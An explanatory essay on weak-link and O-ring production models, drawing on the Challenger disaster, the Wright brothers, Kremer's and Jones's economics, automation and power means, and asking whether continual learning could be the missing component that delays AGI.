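# Weak-link and O-ring models: when one missing component holds back a whole technology, and whether AGI is such a case

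## What it means for a technology to need every component

Some products work only if every part works. Economists describe such products with weak-link models and the O-ring production function, a formula named after the rubber seals in the booster rockets of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart a little over a minute after its launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven people aboard died. The shuttle system had about 2.5 million moving parts, according to NASA's *Space Shuttle Era Facts* (2012). The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a single joint in the right-hand booster, where two rubber O-rings should have kept hot gas from escaping between two segments of the casing, and found that no other element of the shuttle contributed to the failure.

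Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the breadth of ability of a human mind, may or may not be a technology that needs every component. If it is, a single lagging ability could delay AGI until that ability arrived. A common candidate is the ability to learn continually from experience as people do, which today's AI models mostly lack.

A component can work well enough on most days and still cause the whole system to fail, as the shuttle's O-rings did. The Commission found no flight hardware outside the design specifications, and blamed a faulty design that was too sensitive to temperature and several other factors. The air temperature at launch was 36 degrees Fahrenheit (2 degrees Celsius), 15 Fahrenheit degrees colder than at any earlier launch, and cold rubber is slow to spring back after compression. An O-ring at 75 degrees recovers its shape five times as readily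 as one at 30 degrees. Ignition forced the metal faces of the joint slightly apart within about half a second, and the cold rings probably did not spring back fast enough to fill the gap. On earlier flights, the O-rings had shown signs of heat damage after only four of the 21 launches at 61 degrees or warmer, but after every launch below 61 degrees.

### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are complements if more of one raises the value of the other. Ink cartridges, for example, are worth little to someone without a printer. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can replace the other, as oil can replace butter for frying an onion. Many pairs fall somewhere between, and how well one input replaces the other can depend on the circumstances, as a bicycle can replace the bus on a dry day but not in a snowstorm.

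Engineers often add substitutes on purpose, and the Challenger joint had one. Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, put in a second O-ring as a backup, and NASA listed the joint as redundant in November 1980. By 1982, the Presidential Commission recounts, managers at the responsible NASA center had concluded from tests that the backup stopped working once pressure in the motor reached 40 percent of its expected maximum, because the joint bent and no longer held the second ring tightly. That December NASA reclassified a leak past the first ring as a "single-failure point". Several managers still believed that the backup would hold in all but extreme cases, and the shuttle kept flying under a waiver. The second ring was a reliable substitute only during the first fraction of a second of a launch. Nobody could have learned this from the drawings, since the original analysis predicted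 that the joint would close under pressure and only a test showed that it opened.

### Adding, multiplying, and the worst part

Parts can combine into a whole in at least three ways. Their contributions can add, as when two slow apple pickers fill as many crates as one fast one. The worst part can set the result, as in a convoy that moves at the speed of its slowest ship. Multiplication lies between these two, with each part scaling what the others achieve. Kremer's (1993) *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* uses multiplication to model production, with output proportional to the product of the quality of every task. The model assumes that a restaurant cannot replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. It also covers mistakes that reduce a product's value without destroying it, such as slight flaws that make garments sell at half price.

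Suppose a product has three equally important parts, each scored out of 100, with 100 being perfect. Two parts score 90 and one scores 30. The table shows the score of the whole product at the start and after each of two possible improvements.

| How the parts combine | Parts at 90, 90, 30 | Both strong parts raised to 100 | Weak part raised to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add up (average) | 70 | 77 | 80 |
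| They multiply | 24 | 30 | 49 |
| The worst one decides | 30 | 30 | 60 |

If a technology's performance is the sum of its parts, improving any part by one point raises the total by the same amount. If performance is the product of its parts, small improvements to the strong parts still help a little, but doubling the weak part doubles the whole. If the worst part alone determines performance, improving the stronger parts has no effect.

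The bottleneck is the component whose improvement would now raise the performance of the whole the most. In the multiplying and worst-part rows, it is the part at 30. The bottleneck can change as parts improve. If the weak part rises to 95, one of the parts at 90, which had looked like a strength, becomes the bottleneck.

The Challenger disaster can't show whether multiplication or the worst-part rule better describes a technology, because a seal that fails completely scores zero, and both rules then give zero for the whole. The rules give different results only when the weak part is poor but not useless, which is more usual for a technology under development.

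### Necessary, worst and last

Discussions of missing components tend to conflate three claims: that the technology cannot work without a certain part, that this part is currently the worst, and that it will be the last to arrive. The third claim is the strongest and the only one that implies when the whole technology will arrive.

A component being necessary is no reason by itself to expect it to delay a technology. The space shuttle's main engines were necessary, and on Challenger's last flight they ran properly until the fuel supply failed. Being the worst component today is also only weak evidence that a component will cause delay, because components improve at different speeds. Suppose a machine needs two parts that each score 90. The first scores 30 and gains 20 points a year, while the second scores 80 and gains 2. The first part will be ready in three years, but the machine won't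 be ready for five, because the second part improves so slowly.

Flight is a well-documented example. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur Wright (1901) told a meeting of American engineers that the obstacles to flight were of three kinds: wings, engines, and balance and steering. He thought wings and engines were already solved to a certain extent, and that once someone worked out the remaining problem of balance and steering, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". Octave Chanute, president of the engineers' society, had just reminded the audience that the engine had once seemed to be the great obstacle. Fifteen years earlier, the lightest steam motor weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, far too heavy to fly. By 1901 there were steam motors at 10 pounds per horsepower, and attention had shifted to control.

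Wright and Wright's *The Early History of the Airplane* describes what happened next. The brothers' gliders produced much less lift than they had calculated, and they came to believe that the air pressure tables everyone used to design wings were wrong. Wing design had been considered a solved problem, but it needed more work, so they built two testing machines and measured nearly 50 wing shapes. In September and October 1902 they made almost a thousand glides, which showed that their system of control worked. They had expected no trouble with the propeller, since it is in effect a wing that travels in a spiral, but they then found no usable theory and spent several months working one out. The first powered flight, on December 17, 1903, lasted 12 seconds.

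Wright was right that control was necessary, and he had a good case that it was the worst part in 1901, but it was not the last problem to solve. A forecaster who watched only control would have expected powered flight in the autumn of 1902, about fourteen months too early. That is a small error for a forecast, and one invention cannot show how large such errors usually are, but it does show how they arise. The conspicuous problem had kept people from testing the other parts hard enough to find their faults. Control was not fully solved either, and in 1904 the machine still sometimes rolled over sideways in a turn, whatever the operator did.

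### What counts as AGI

Everyone at Kitty Hawk could see whether the machine had flown. AGI has no comparable test, because people use the term to mean different things.

The "general" in AGI refers to breadth, which George Musser distinguishes from skill in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Musser's examples are a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text), which were barely articulate but general. Musser writes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, but that by others AI systems still lack essential faculties.

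*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts published definitions of AGI by what each one counts as achieving it. Some list human mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares an AI with a well-educated adult across ten of them. Others are based on the work a system can do. One survey of experts used the phrase "high-level machine intelligence" for the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Still others measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Aguilera Briones then tested the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on mental abilities or learning efficiency. The result for economic definitions was inconclusive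 because there was too little evidence that AI was replacing labor. One person did the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so particular verdicts may have changed since. The disagreement has continued. OpenAI's president greeted the company's GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 with "Welcome to the AGI era", but Bauschard (2026) notes in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that the company did not officially declare that it had built AGI.

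What makes an ability necessary for AGI depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI means having every ability on a list, each one is necessary by definition. If it means being able to do certain work, testing can show whether the work requires a given ability. For example, an AI that cannot remember last week might still keep a company's books if it can look up last week's entries.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) tries to base the list on facts about people. It treats general intelligence as sufficiency in every mental domain, on the grounds that an extreme deficiency in one domain typically causes a person significant impairment. People are a reasonable starting point because they are the only undisputed example of general intelligence, but it is much less clear whether the argument carries over to machines. Language models can already use other programs to compensate for their weaknesses,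 and a missing ability need not impair a machine as it would a person.

### What an AI that does not learn on the job lacks

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, most of which are its weights, and a program that uses them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes weights as numerical components that are produced by training on data and determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. After release, the weights normally stay fixed, so every user's request runs through the same numbers without changing them.

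The model's input does change from one request to the next. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, including the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. If a bookkeeper pastes in a firm's rules for classifying expenses, the model can apply them to a hundred receipts even if its training data contained no such rules. In this process, called in-context learning, the model uses information in its current input without any change to its weights. Once the rules drop out of the window, because the conversation has ended or has grown too long, the model retains nothing of them.

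Continual learning means acquiring lasting knowledge and skills from experience after deployment, without losing old skills. Suppose a human bookkeeper and an AI model start the same job with the same written rules. After six months, the bookkeeper will rarely need to look at the rules. She will know which supplier always gets the tax wrong and which manager forgets to send receipts, and she will still be able to do arithmetic. The model's weights will be unchanged, so anything it learned from the supplier's mistakes will be lost unless somebody wrote it down and supplies it again.

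Developers can and do train released models further, which is called fine-tuning, but there are two obstacles to doing it continually. The first is that new training can damage earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The second is that changing a model invalidates the checks it has passed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model accumulates a benchmark report, a review by testers who try to make it misbehave, integration tests and, increasingly, an outside sign-off, all of which apply to one exact set of weights. The paper argues that losing this certification, more than the cost of computing, holds back continual learning in deployed systems. It proposes a way to learn without altering the released file, but anyone who wanted to update the model itself every night would still face the problem. A model's failure to learn on the job is therefore partly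 a result of how its developers choose to release it.

There are also ways around fixed weights. A model can write notes to a file and read them back into its context window the next day, and software around the model can search a store of past work for whatever seems relevant. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines the goal as growing competence in a changing world, without specifying how a system achieves it. After comparing several methods, it concludes that continual learning is not a single capability, since outside aids can handle some kinds of change while others require new weights. Notes and search are therefore somewhat like the second O-ring. They can substitute for new weights under some conditions, and tests are needed to find out how wide that range of conditions is.

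Someone can think continual learning is indispensable without expecting a long wait for it. Rich Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning (training by reward), says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he wants AI agents that learn constantly from their own experience. He also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Sutton has co-founded a company to build such agents, which gives him a reason to be optimistic. Still, the two views are consistent, and a forecaster who accepted both would expect some other component to arrive last.

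## Kremer's O-ring production function

Kremer considers a firm whose product requires n tasks, with one worker for each. The firm's expected output is

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

Here y is output, and E(y) is its average over many repetitions. The letter k stands for capital, such as machinery. The exponent α is between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before. B is output per worker when the firm has one unit of capital and everybody performs perfectly. Such a firm produces nB in total, and the q's scale this figure down.

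Each q measures a worker's skill at one task as the average share of the product's full value that remains after that worker has done the task. The formula treats three kinds of workers the same, with a q of 0.95 for each: one who does the task perfectly 95 percent of the time and otherwise ruins the product, one who always lowers its value by 5 percent, and one who half the time makes a mistake that lowers it by 10 percent.

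Under this formula, small errors greatly reduce the value of a product that takes many tasks to make. If every q is 0.99, a product keeps 90 percent of its value on average over 10 tasks, 37 percent over 100 tasks, and about 0.004 percent over 1,000. To keep half the value over 1,000 tasks, each worker could ruin the product no more than about once in 1,400 attempts.

However, the number of tasks is meaningful only together with the q's. Kremer notes that a waiter's work can count as one task with a q of 0.97, or as three tasks (orders, serving and payment), each with a q of about 0.99, and the product is the same. A process is more fragile when it has more chances for a costly mistake, as building a car does compared with building a bicycle. Dividing the same work into more tasks does not make it more fragile. Likewise, listing fifty mental abilities instead of ten does not make the mind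 they describe more fragile.

### Why skilled workers end up together

If one worker's skill q improves slightly while the others' skills stay the same, output rises by that improvement times nBk^α times the product of the other workers' q's. A good worker is therefore worth more to a firm whose other workers are good. In economic terms, the cross-derivative of output with respect to any two workers' skills is positive.

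Suppose a product has two tasks, and the economy has two workers with a q of 0.9 and two with a q of 0.5. Leaving out the constants, matched pairs produce 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, while mixed pairs produce 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. Matched pairs produce more for any two different skill levels a and b, because a² + b² exceeds 2ab by (a − b)². Nobody has to plan this arrangement, because a firm that already employs one 0.9 worker can offer the other one higher pay than a firm that employs a 0.5 worker can. The first firm gains 0.36 from hiring that worker instead of a 0.5 worker, while the second gains only 0.20.

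Matching turns small differences in skill into large differences in output. With ten tasks, a firm whose workers all have a q of 0.99 produces 51 percent more than one whose workers all have 0.95, if both use the same capital. Firms with more skilled workers also use more capital, since their workers waste less of it through mistakes. If each firm chooses how much capital to use and α is one third, the gap grows to 86 percent.

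Kremer used the model to explain why secretaries earn more at investment banks than at retail banks, and why incomes differ so much between countries. He acknowledged that each of these facts could have other causes. In *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin give a 60 to 70 percent chance that this kind of complementarity is the main reason for differences between firms, but only a 25 to 30 percent chance that it is the main reason for differences between countries. Rereading Kremer's paper did little to change their minds. Fradkin offers basketball as a counterexample to the prediction that the most skilled workers will work together, since the biggest stars mostly play on different teams.

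Workers could be perfectly matched by skill even if production were less fragile than the basic formula implies. Kremer considers a milder version that raises the whole product of the q's to a small power. The cross-derivative is still positive, so skilled workers still work together, but mistakes reduce output much less. With 100 tasks, each at q = 0.99, and an exponent of 1/200, output is 99.5 percent of the maximum instead of 37 percent. Kremer regards the choice between the two versions as an empirical question whose answer probably differs between industries.

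### The order and number of tasks

The basic formula ignores the order of tasks. In Kremer's sequential version, workers can detect a mistake at each stage and discard the item before anyone wastes more work on it. In Rembrandt's workshop, for example, one assistant prepared the canvas and another painted most of the figure. If the result was acceptable, Rembrandt painted the face and hands.

In this version the best workers take the last stages, where a mistake destroys the most valuable input. Suppose a product has two stages, and one worker has a q of 0.5 and the other 0.9. If the weaker worker goes first, 100 attempts at the first stage leave 50 good items, and 50 attempts at the second stage leave 45. If the stronger worker goes first, 100 attempts leave 90 good items, and 90 more attempts leave the same 45, for a total of 190 attempts instead of 150.

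Firms can also choose how complicated a product to make. Kremer lets B depend on n, so that a more complex product is worth more per task, though each additional task adds less than the last. Setting capital aside, the firm chooses the n that maximizes output per worker, q^n × B(n). An extra task pays as long as it raises B by a larger percentage than it lowers q^n. The best n satisfies

−log q = B′(n)/B(n)

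where log is the natural logarithm and B′(n) is the rate at which B grows with n. When q is close to 1, the left side is roughly the failure rate, 1 − q. Better workers have a lower failure rate, so they can go on adding tasks for longer before the next one stops paying.

For example, if B grows with the square root of n, the best number of tasks is about 10 for workers with a q of 0.95, 50 for workers with 0.99 and 500 for workers with 0.999. In all three cases the product keeps about 60 percent of its full value on average. The better workers use all their extra reliability to make something more complicated, so their failure rates would be the same as those of the other workers. Kremer thought this could help explain why rich countries specialize in complicated products such as aircraft, and poorer countries in simpler ones such as textiles.

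### What improving a weak part is worth

When the parts' scores are multiplied together, improving any part by a given percentage raises the result by the same percentage. In the earlier example, parts scoring 90, 90 and 30 gave 24.3. Raising either a strong part by a tenth, to 99, or the weak part by a tenth, to 33, brings the result to 26.7.

The weak part still deserves more attention. One point is a larger percentage of 30 than of 90, so adding a point to the weak part raises the total three times as much. The weak part also has more room to improve. Perfecting one of the strong parts would raise the total by 11 percent, while perfecting the weak part would more than triple it. But a developer with a limited budget might do better to improve a strong part first if the same percentage gain cost much more in the weak part. If only the weakest part counted, improving a strong one would not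 raise the total at all.

Kremer's function is therefore milder than the rule that only the weakest part counts, even though it gives a lower total here (24.3 instead of 30). The difference shrinks as a part's score approaches zero. If the third part scores 1 instead of 30, perfecting the other two raises the total only from 0.8 to 1. That is a gain of 23 percent, but it is too small to notice in a product that barely works.

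A bottleneck also affects people's incentives to improve the other parts. Kremer imagines that every worker's q halves in two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting. Output falls by 75 percent. The payoff from greater skill in every other task also falls by 75 percent, so the people who do those tasks have less reason to train. The payoff in the two weak tasks falls by only half, so they become relatively more attractive to work on. The model gives some reason to expect effort to shift toward a bottleneck, but it also implies that a bottleneck can slow progress elsewhere.

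### Backups and foolproof work

Kremer assumes that mistakes are independent, so one worker's failure doesn't change the chance of another's. Multiplying the q's understates how often everything goes right if failures tend to occur together. If two tasks each succeed 90 percent of the time, both succeed 81 percent of the time when their failures are independent, but 90 percent of the time when they always fail together.

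The other main assumption is that quantity cannot replace quality. Engineers avoid this limit with redundancy, by adding spare copies of a part. If each copy works with probability q and failures are independent, all m copies fail with probability (1 − q)^m, so the task succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. The table shows the effect on a machine with 100 tasks and parts that each work 90 percent of the time.

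| Copies of each part | Chance that one task succeeds | Chance that all 100 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.00003 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

Using three times as many parts makes a system that would almost certainly fail likely to work, even though no part is more reliable. But the calculation assumes that parts fail independently, and with backup parts, shared causes of failure lower the chance of success instead of raising it. If two copies always fail together, the second adds nothing. Challenger's two O-rings were in the same joint on the same cold morning, so multiplying their separate failure rates would have greatly underestimated the chance that both would fail.

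Whether redundancy helps also depends on what q measures. Kremer's formula can give the same q to a part that usually works perfectly but occasionally fails completely and to a chef whose every dish is slightly disappointing. A backup helps with the part but not with the chef, because a second chef of the same kind would cook equally disappointing dishes.

Backups reverse the rule about matching. Kremer mentions two pilots, one of whom takes over if the other fails. With skills of 0.9 and 0.5 again, matched pairs succeed with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.75, for a total of 1.74. Mixed pairs each succeed with a probability of 0.95, for a total of 1.90. The cross-derivative is now negative because a good backup makes the first pilot's skill less important. Pairing the strongest with the weakest is therefore best.

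A whole process can have a backup too. Benzell points out that there are now several ways to reach space, each with its own weak links, so any one weak link matters less than it did in the shuttle's day. Sometimes a firm has to build the alternative itself. Kremer recounts that McDonald's could not buy good enough beef in Russia or import it, so it arranged its own production. That removed one bottleneck but made the company responsible for more steps, any of which could go wrong.

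Other jobs never had the O-ring property. Garett Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, models an economy with both kinds of job. The O-ring sector follows Kremer's formula. In the Foolproof sector, which includes gardening and house cleaning, two mediocre workers can replace one excellent one, and each extra worker adds less than the last. Skilled workers can move freely between the sectors, so they earn the same in both.

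Jones compares workers with a q of 1 and workers with a q of 0.9. In an O-ring process with two tasks, a pair of the less skilled workers would produce 81 percent as much as a skilled pair. In the Foolproof sector, each of them produces 90 percent as much as a skilled worker and earns 90 percent of the pay, so they stay there and pay differences within the country are small. But in a country whose best workers have a q of 0.9, O-ring firms with ten tasks instead of two would produce only 35 percent as much per worker as firms whose workers have a q of 1, before counting the capital they fail to attract.

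Jones built the model to explain why, in earlier research, national mathematics and science scores predicted large differences in economic performance between countries but only modest differences in what immigrants from those countries earned in the United States. The model fits this pattern, but other differences between countries, such as their institutions, might explain it too. Jones acknowledges that the sharp division into two sectors makes income gaps "too easy" to explain. The division is still useful for thinking about a technology with one poor component. Such a technology may be useful for many tasks where mistakes do little harm long before anyone can rely on it for tasks where one mistake ruins everything.

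### When machines take over some of the tasks

Kremer's formula implies that when a machine makes one step of a process more reliable, the remaining steps become more valuable. David Autor concluded from this in 2015 that automating some steps raises the value of the human work that remains (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, 2022). Gans and Goldfarb add in *O-Ring Automation* (2026) that automation also gives the worker more time for that work.

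Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out their notation. A job has n tasks, and its output is the product of their qualities. A worker has h hours to divide among the tasks, and h_s hours spent on task s produce a quality of a × h_s, where a is the worker's productivity. For any task, the firm can instead rent a machine of fixed quality θ at a cost of r. If machines do k of the tasks (k no longer stands for capital), the worker divides the hours equally among the rest, and output is

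θ^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k)

Quality in this model can exceed 1, unlike Kremer's q. Suppose n = 3, h = 6, a = 1, θ = 3 and r = 20, with rent measured in units of output.

| Tasks automated (k) | Hours on each remaining task | Output | Output minus rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 × 3 × 6 = 54 | 14 |
| 3 | none | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | −33 |

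The first machine raises output by 19, which does not cover its rent of 20. The second raises output by another 27. The firm should therefore rent two machines or none, which is what Gans and Goldfarb mean by bundled adoption. If θ rose slowly from a low level, the firm would rent nothing until θ reached about 2.8 and would then automate two tasks at once. Steady technical progress would look like a sudden change to an outside observer. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) also derives sudden adoption from O-ring production, but attributes it to which tasks are next to each other in a workflow.

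A machine can be worth using even if it is worse than the worker. In the example, the worker starts with a quality of 2 on each task. If the first machine were free, it would raise output at any quality above 0.89, because the worker could spend three hours instead of two on each of the other tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can take more care over strategy.

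The focus mechanism works only if extra time improves the remaining work. Benzell objects that if height stopped mattering in basketball, a tall player could not convert the spare height into agility. Fradkin thought this unfair to the model, which is about time, not talent, but the objection does show where the mechanism would fail, since a worker who lacks the necessary knowledge may do no better with six hours than with two. Benzell also notes that automation can help even then, because it removes a weak link. If the worker in the example gained nothing from the extra time, the first machine would still raise output from 8 to 12.

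Pay can rise under partial automation because the worker's time becomes more productive. An extra hour of work adds 4 units of output before automation and 9 with two machines. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks are complements, common measures of a job's exposure to AI, which add up the risk to each task separately, overstate how many workers machines will displace. But higher productivity does not guarantee more jobs. Imas imagines a firm in which ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker can now make ten a day, and customers still want only ten a day in total, the firm needs one worker.

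Growiec finds in *Automation, Partial and Full* that automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work in the others, while automating all of them lowers it. In the example, suppose θ keeps rising and the worker's pay has reached 20, the same as a machine's rent. The firm replaces the worker once θ passes 6, the quality the worker achieves by spending all six hours on one task. Just before that point, an extra hour of the worker's time adds 36 units of output, but just after it the firm has no use for the worker. Gans adds that pay becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible threat, because the firm can then bargain harder.

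Firms also have more reason to automate the last task than the earlier ones. Imas compares two firms that could each spend $10 million to automate one task. The first has 19 other tasks that still need a person, so it must keep paying a worker, while the second has no other tasks left and saves the whole wage. An AI developer would have a similar reason to invest heavily in an ability once it was the only one missing. That investment could bring the last component sooner, if lack of money is what is delaying it.

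## From product to weakest link, and what each implies for dates

Averaging, multiplying and counting only the worst part look like separate rules, but one formula with an adjustable exponent connects them. The power mean of n scores, with exponent p, is

M_p = ((1/n) Σ xᵢ^p)^(1/p)

where xᵢ is the score of part i and Σ means the sum over all n parts. To calculate it, raise each score to the power p, take the ordinary average, and then reverse the power. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which gives the average speed of a trip whose stages are equally long. The formula breaks down at exactly p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product. As p falls toward minus infinity, the lowest score dominates and the result approaches the minimum.

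Economists usually describe the same family by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − p), which measures how readily a firm switches between inputs. If one input becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to another, the ratio of the first to the second in the firm's cheapest mix falls by about σ percent. At σ = 0 the mix doesn't change with prices, just as a bicycle maker buys two wheels for every frame whatever wheels cost.

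The table applies four members of the family to a product with parts at 90, 90 and 10.

| Type of mean | p | σ | Parts at 90, 90, 10 | Weak part raised to 20 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1 | infinite | 63 | 67 | 5% |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 1 | 43 | 55 | 26% |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 1/2 | 24.5 | 41.5 | 69% |
| Minimum | minus infinity | 0 | 10 | 20 | 100% |

The same product can therefore look nearly two-thirds finished or barely begun, depending on p. The choice of p also matters for AI, because *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* applies this family to AI test scores.

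Kremer's formula is the geometric mean raised to the power n, where n is the number of parts. For a fixed n, both measures give the same ranking of any two products and the same bottleneck, but they differ in how much a shortfall matters. Charles Jones (not Garett Jones, who proposed the Foolproof sector) objected to Kremer's version on these grounds in *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development* (2007). Suppose workers in rich countries never fail at a task and workers in poor countries fail half the time. With five tasks, Kremer's formula makes rich countries 32 times as productive. With 20 tasks the ratio is over a million, and nobody knows how many tasks a modern economy has. The geometric mean keeps the essential feature of the O-ring story, that a zero anywhere makes the result zero, but gives a ratio of 2 however many tasks there are.

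Multiplying the scores is still correct when they are independent probabilities that each part works, but if they are grades of quality, a low product may only reflect a large number of fairly good parts.

### How tightly one weak part binds

If p is 0 or higher, good enough strong parts can make up for any weak part that scores above zero. Below 0 there is a ceiling. When the other inputs become infinite, their terms in the sum vanish, because a negative power of a huge number is close to zero. That leaves

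M_p = n^(1/|p|) × (the weak input)

With three inputs, one of them weak at 10, the ceiling on output is 30 for the harmonic mean, 17 when p is −2, and 12.5 when p is −5. But it is 90 when p is −1/2, and 100 for a harmonic mean of ten inputs. Every input is essential in all these cases, because a zero in any one would make output zero, yet in some of them the weak input hardly restricts output.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a stricter formula to model how much weak links would slow growth from automation. It adds up the tasks' terms without dividing by n. With σ below 1, total output would equal the scarcest task's output only if the output of every other task were infinite. Real outputs are finite, so total output is always lower than the scarcest task's output.

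A worker who does several steps in turn finishes fewer items an hour than her slowest step alone would allow. Suppose she can do the first step at 90 items an hour, the second at 90 and the third at 10. Each item takes 40 seconds, then another 40 seconds, then six minutes, so she finishes 8.2 an hour. The harmonic mean of the three rates is 24.5, exactly three times as much. Speeding up the slow step to 20 an hour raises both figures by 69 percent.

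The two versions give different results when the number of tasks changes. Adding a fourth step at 90 an hour lowers the worker's output to 7.5 but raises the harmonic mean to 30. Jones and Tonetti therefore warn that new tasks could easily reduce output in their model, and they treat inventions as new ways to do old tasks, such as tilling soil with a tractor instead of an ox. The averaged version suits test scores better, because adding a test that a mind does well on doesn't make the mind worse.

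### Strengthening the weak link

Charles Jones developed his weak-link model to explain why the richest countries had more than 50 times the income per person of the poorest. His example is a sock factory in China. It needs yarn, knitting machines, healthy workers and electricity, but also export licenses, buyers and protection from thieves, and a failure in any of these can leave the socks unsold. Jones supposes that poor countries are on average about half as productive as rich ones at such activities, but do very badly at more of them. Because the activities are complements, doing very badly at a few reduces what the rest can produce.

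The factory's owner can respond by moving people and money to the weak activity. Suppose three activities have productivities of 90, 90 and 10 per unit of effort, the owner has three units of effort to divide among them, and output equals the lowest of the three results. An equal division gives 90, 90 and 10, so output is 10. If the owner instead puts 2.45 units into the weak activity and 0.27 into each of the others, all three produce 24.5, which is the harmonic mean from the table. Jones proves that, in general, the best division of resources turns the minimum into the harmonic mean. If σ starts at 1/2, the best division raises it to an effective 2/3. So even if a technology's physical design limits it to the level of its weakest component, that component can hold it back less in practice, as long as the builders are free to move their effort.

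With σ at 1/2, Jones's model predicts that rich countries will have 43 times the income of poor ones if both allocate resources well, and 67 times if both spread resources evenly. The actual ratio between countries near the top and near the bottom was 32 in 1999. This comparison is weak evidence for the weak-link theory, because Jones had no good measurement of σ and picked values for the frequency of very bad activities that he hoped were not too extreme. Complementarity also contributes less than the theory's name suggests, multiplying the initial twofold gap by only 1.3 to 1.5. Most of the rest comes from feedback: poor electricity supply hampers transport, which makes it harder to get equipment for power stations, and low output leaves less to invest. Intermediate goods carry this feedback, and they come before weak links in the title of the published version, Jones's (2011) *Intermediate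 Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*.

### When the best part counts

The opposite of the weakest-link rule is one where only the largest contribution counts. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good, which everyone in a community can use whoever pays for it, was the sum of what each person contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it could also be the smallest contribution or the largest. The smallest counts when each person has a veto over the total, as when each landowner around a low-lying island maintains one stretch of the dike. The largest counts when there is a single overwhelming prize and anyone's effort might secure it. If ten laboratories look for a cure, patients need only the best result, even if the other nine fail.

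The rule for combining individual efforts affects how hard people try. With a weakest-link good such as a sea defense, a landowner whose neighbors have all built their dikes to two meters can't leave the work to them, because the sea will come in over his stretch. With a best-shot good such as a cure, a laboratory that expects another to find it can save its money. Hirshleifer concluded that communities come closer to providing enough of a weakest-link good than of an ordinary one, and do worst with best-shot goods. He used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing his duty. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the predictions by having participants contribute in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed them.

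Economists call the cases between these extremes "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, and Cornes (2007) analyzes them. Power means cover these cases too. An exponent p above 1 gives extra weight to high scores, and as p grows, the mean approaches the maximum.

A technology depends on its best part when the parts are alternative attempts at the same thing, and on its worst part when each does something the others can't. Most technologies involve both. An airplane needed an engine, wings and controls, but any workable engine would do. An economy can also follow different rules at different stages. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, an earlier version of Charles Jones's 2011 article, combines complementary inputs in production with consumers who switch easily between finished goods. In that model, weak links hold back each producer, but total output depends disproportionately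 on the most productive producers.

### From levels to dates

The choice of average changes when a technology reaches a given overall score. Suppose two parts stay at 90, the third starts at 10 and gains 10 points a year, and the product becomes useful at an overall score of 60. The ordinary average is already above 60. The geometric mean reaches 60 after 1.7 years, the harmonic mean after 2.6 and the minimum after 5. If the product has to score 90, all four rules give eight years, because the overall score cannot reach 90 before the weak part does unless the strong parts improve. Disagreements about p therefore matter most for products that are useful while some of their parts are still mediocre.

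If a technology needs every component to reach some threshold, it arrives when the last component is ready. That can be much later than the forecasts for the individual components suggest. Suppose each of five components has a 50 percent chance of being ready by a certain year. If they are independent, the chance that all five are ready is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. For the technology to have an even chance of being ready by that year, each component would need a chance of about 87 percent.

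Expected waiting times show the same effect. Suppose each component takes 10 years on average, and its chance of arriving in the next year never changes, however long people have already waited. (Statisticians call this an exponential wait.) With five components missing, there are five chances for something to arrive, so the first takes only 10/5 = 2 years on average. The second takes another 10/4 = 2.5 years, and so on:

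10/5 + 10/4 + 10/3 + 10/2 + 10/1 = 22.8 years

Nearly half of that time passes while only one component is missing. In this example, the last component is no harder than the others and just happened to come last, but it would seem uniquely difficult to people living through those years.

The result changes if one component is harder than the others. If four components take 2 years on average and the fifth takes 10, the expected wait for all five is 10.9 years, barely longer than for the fifth alone. Estimating a technology's date from its slowest component is roughly right in this case, but gives a date that is far too early when several components are about equally slow.

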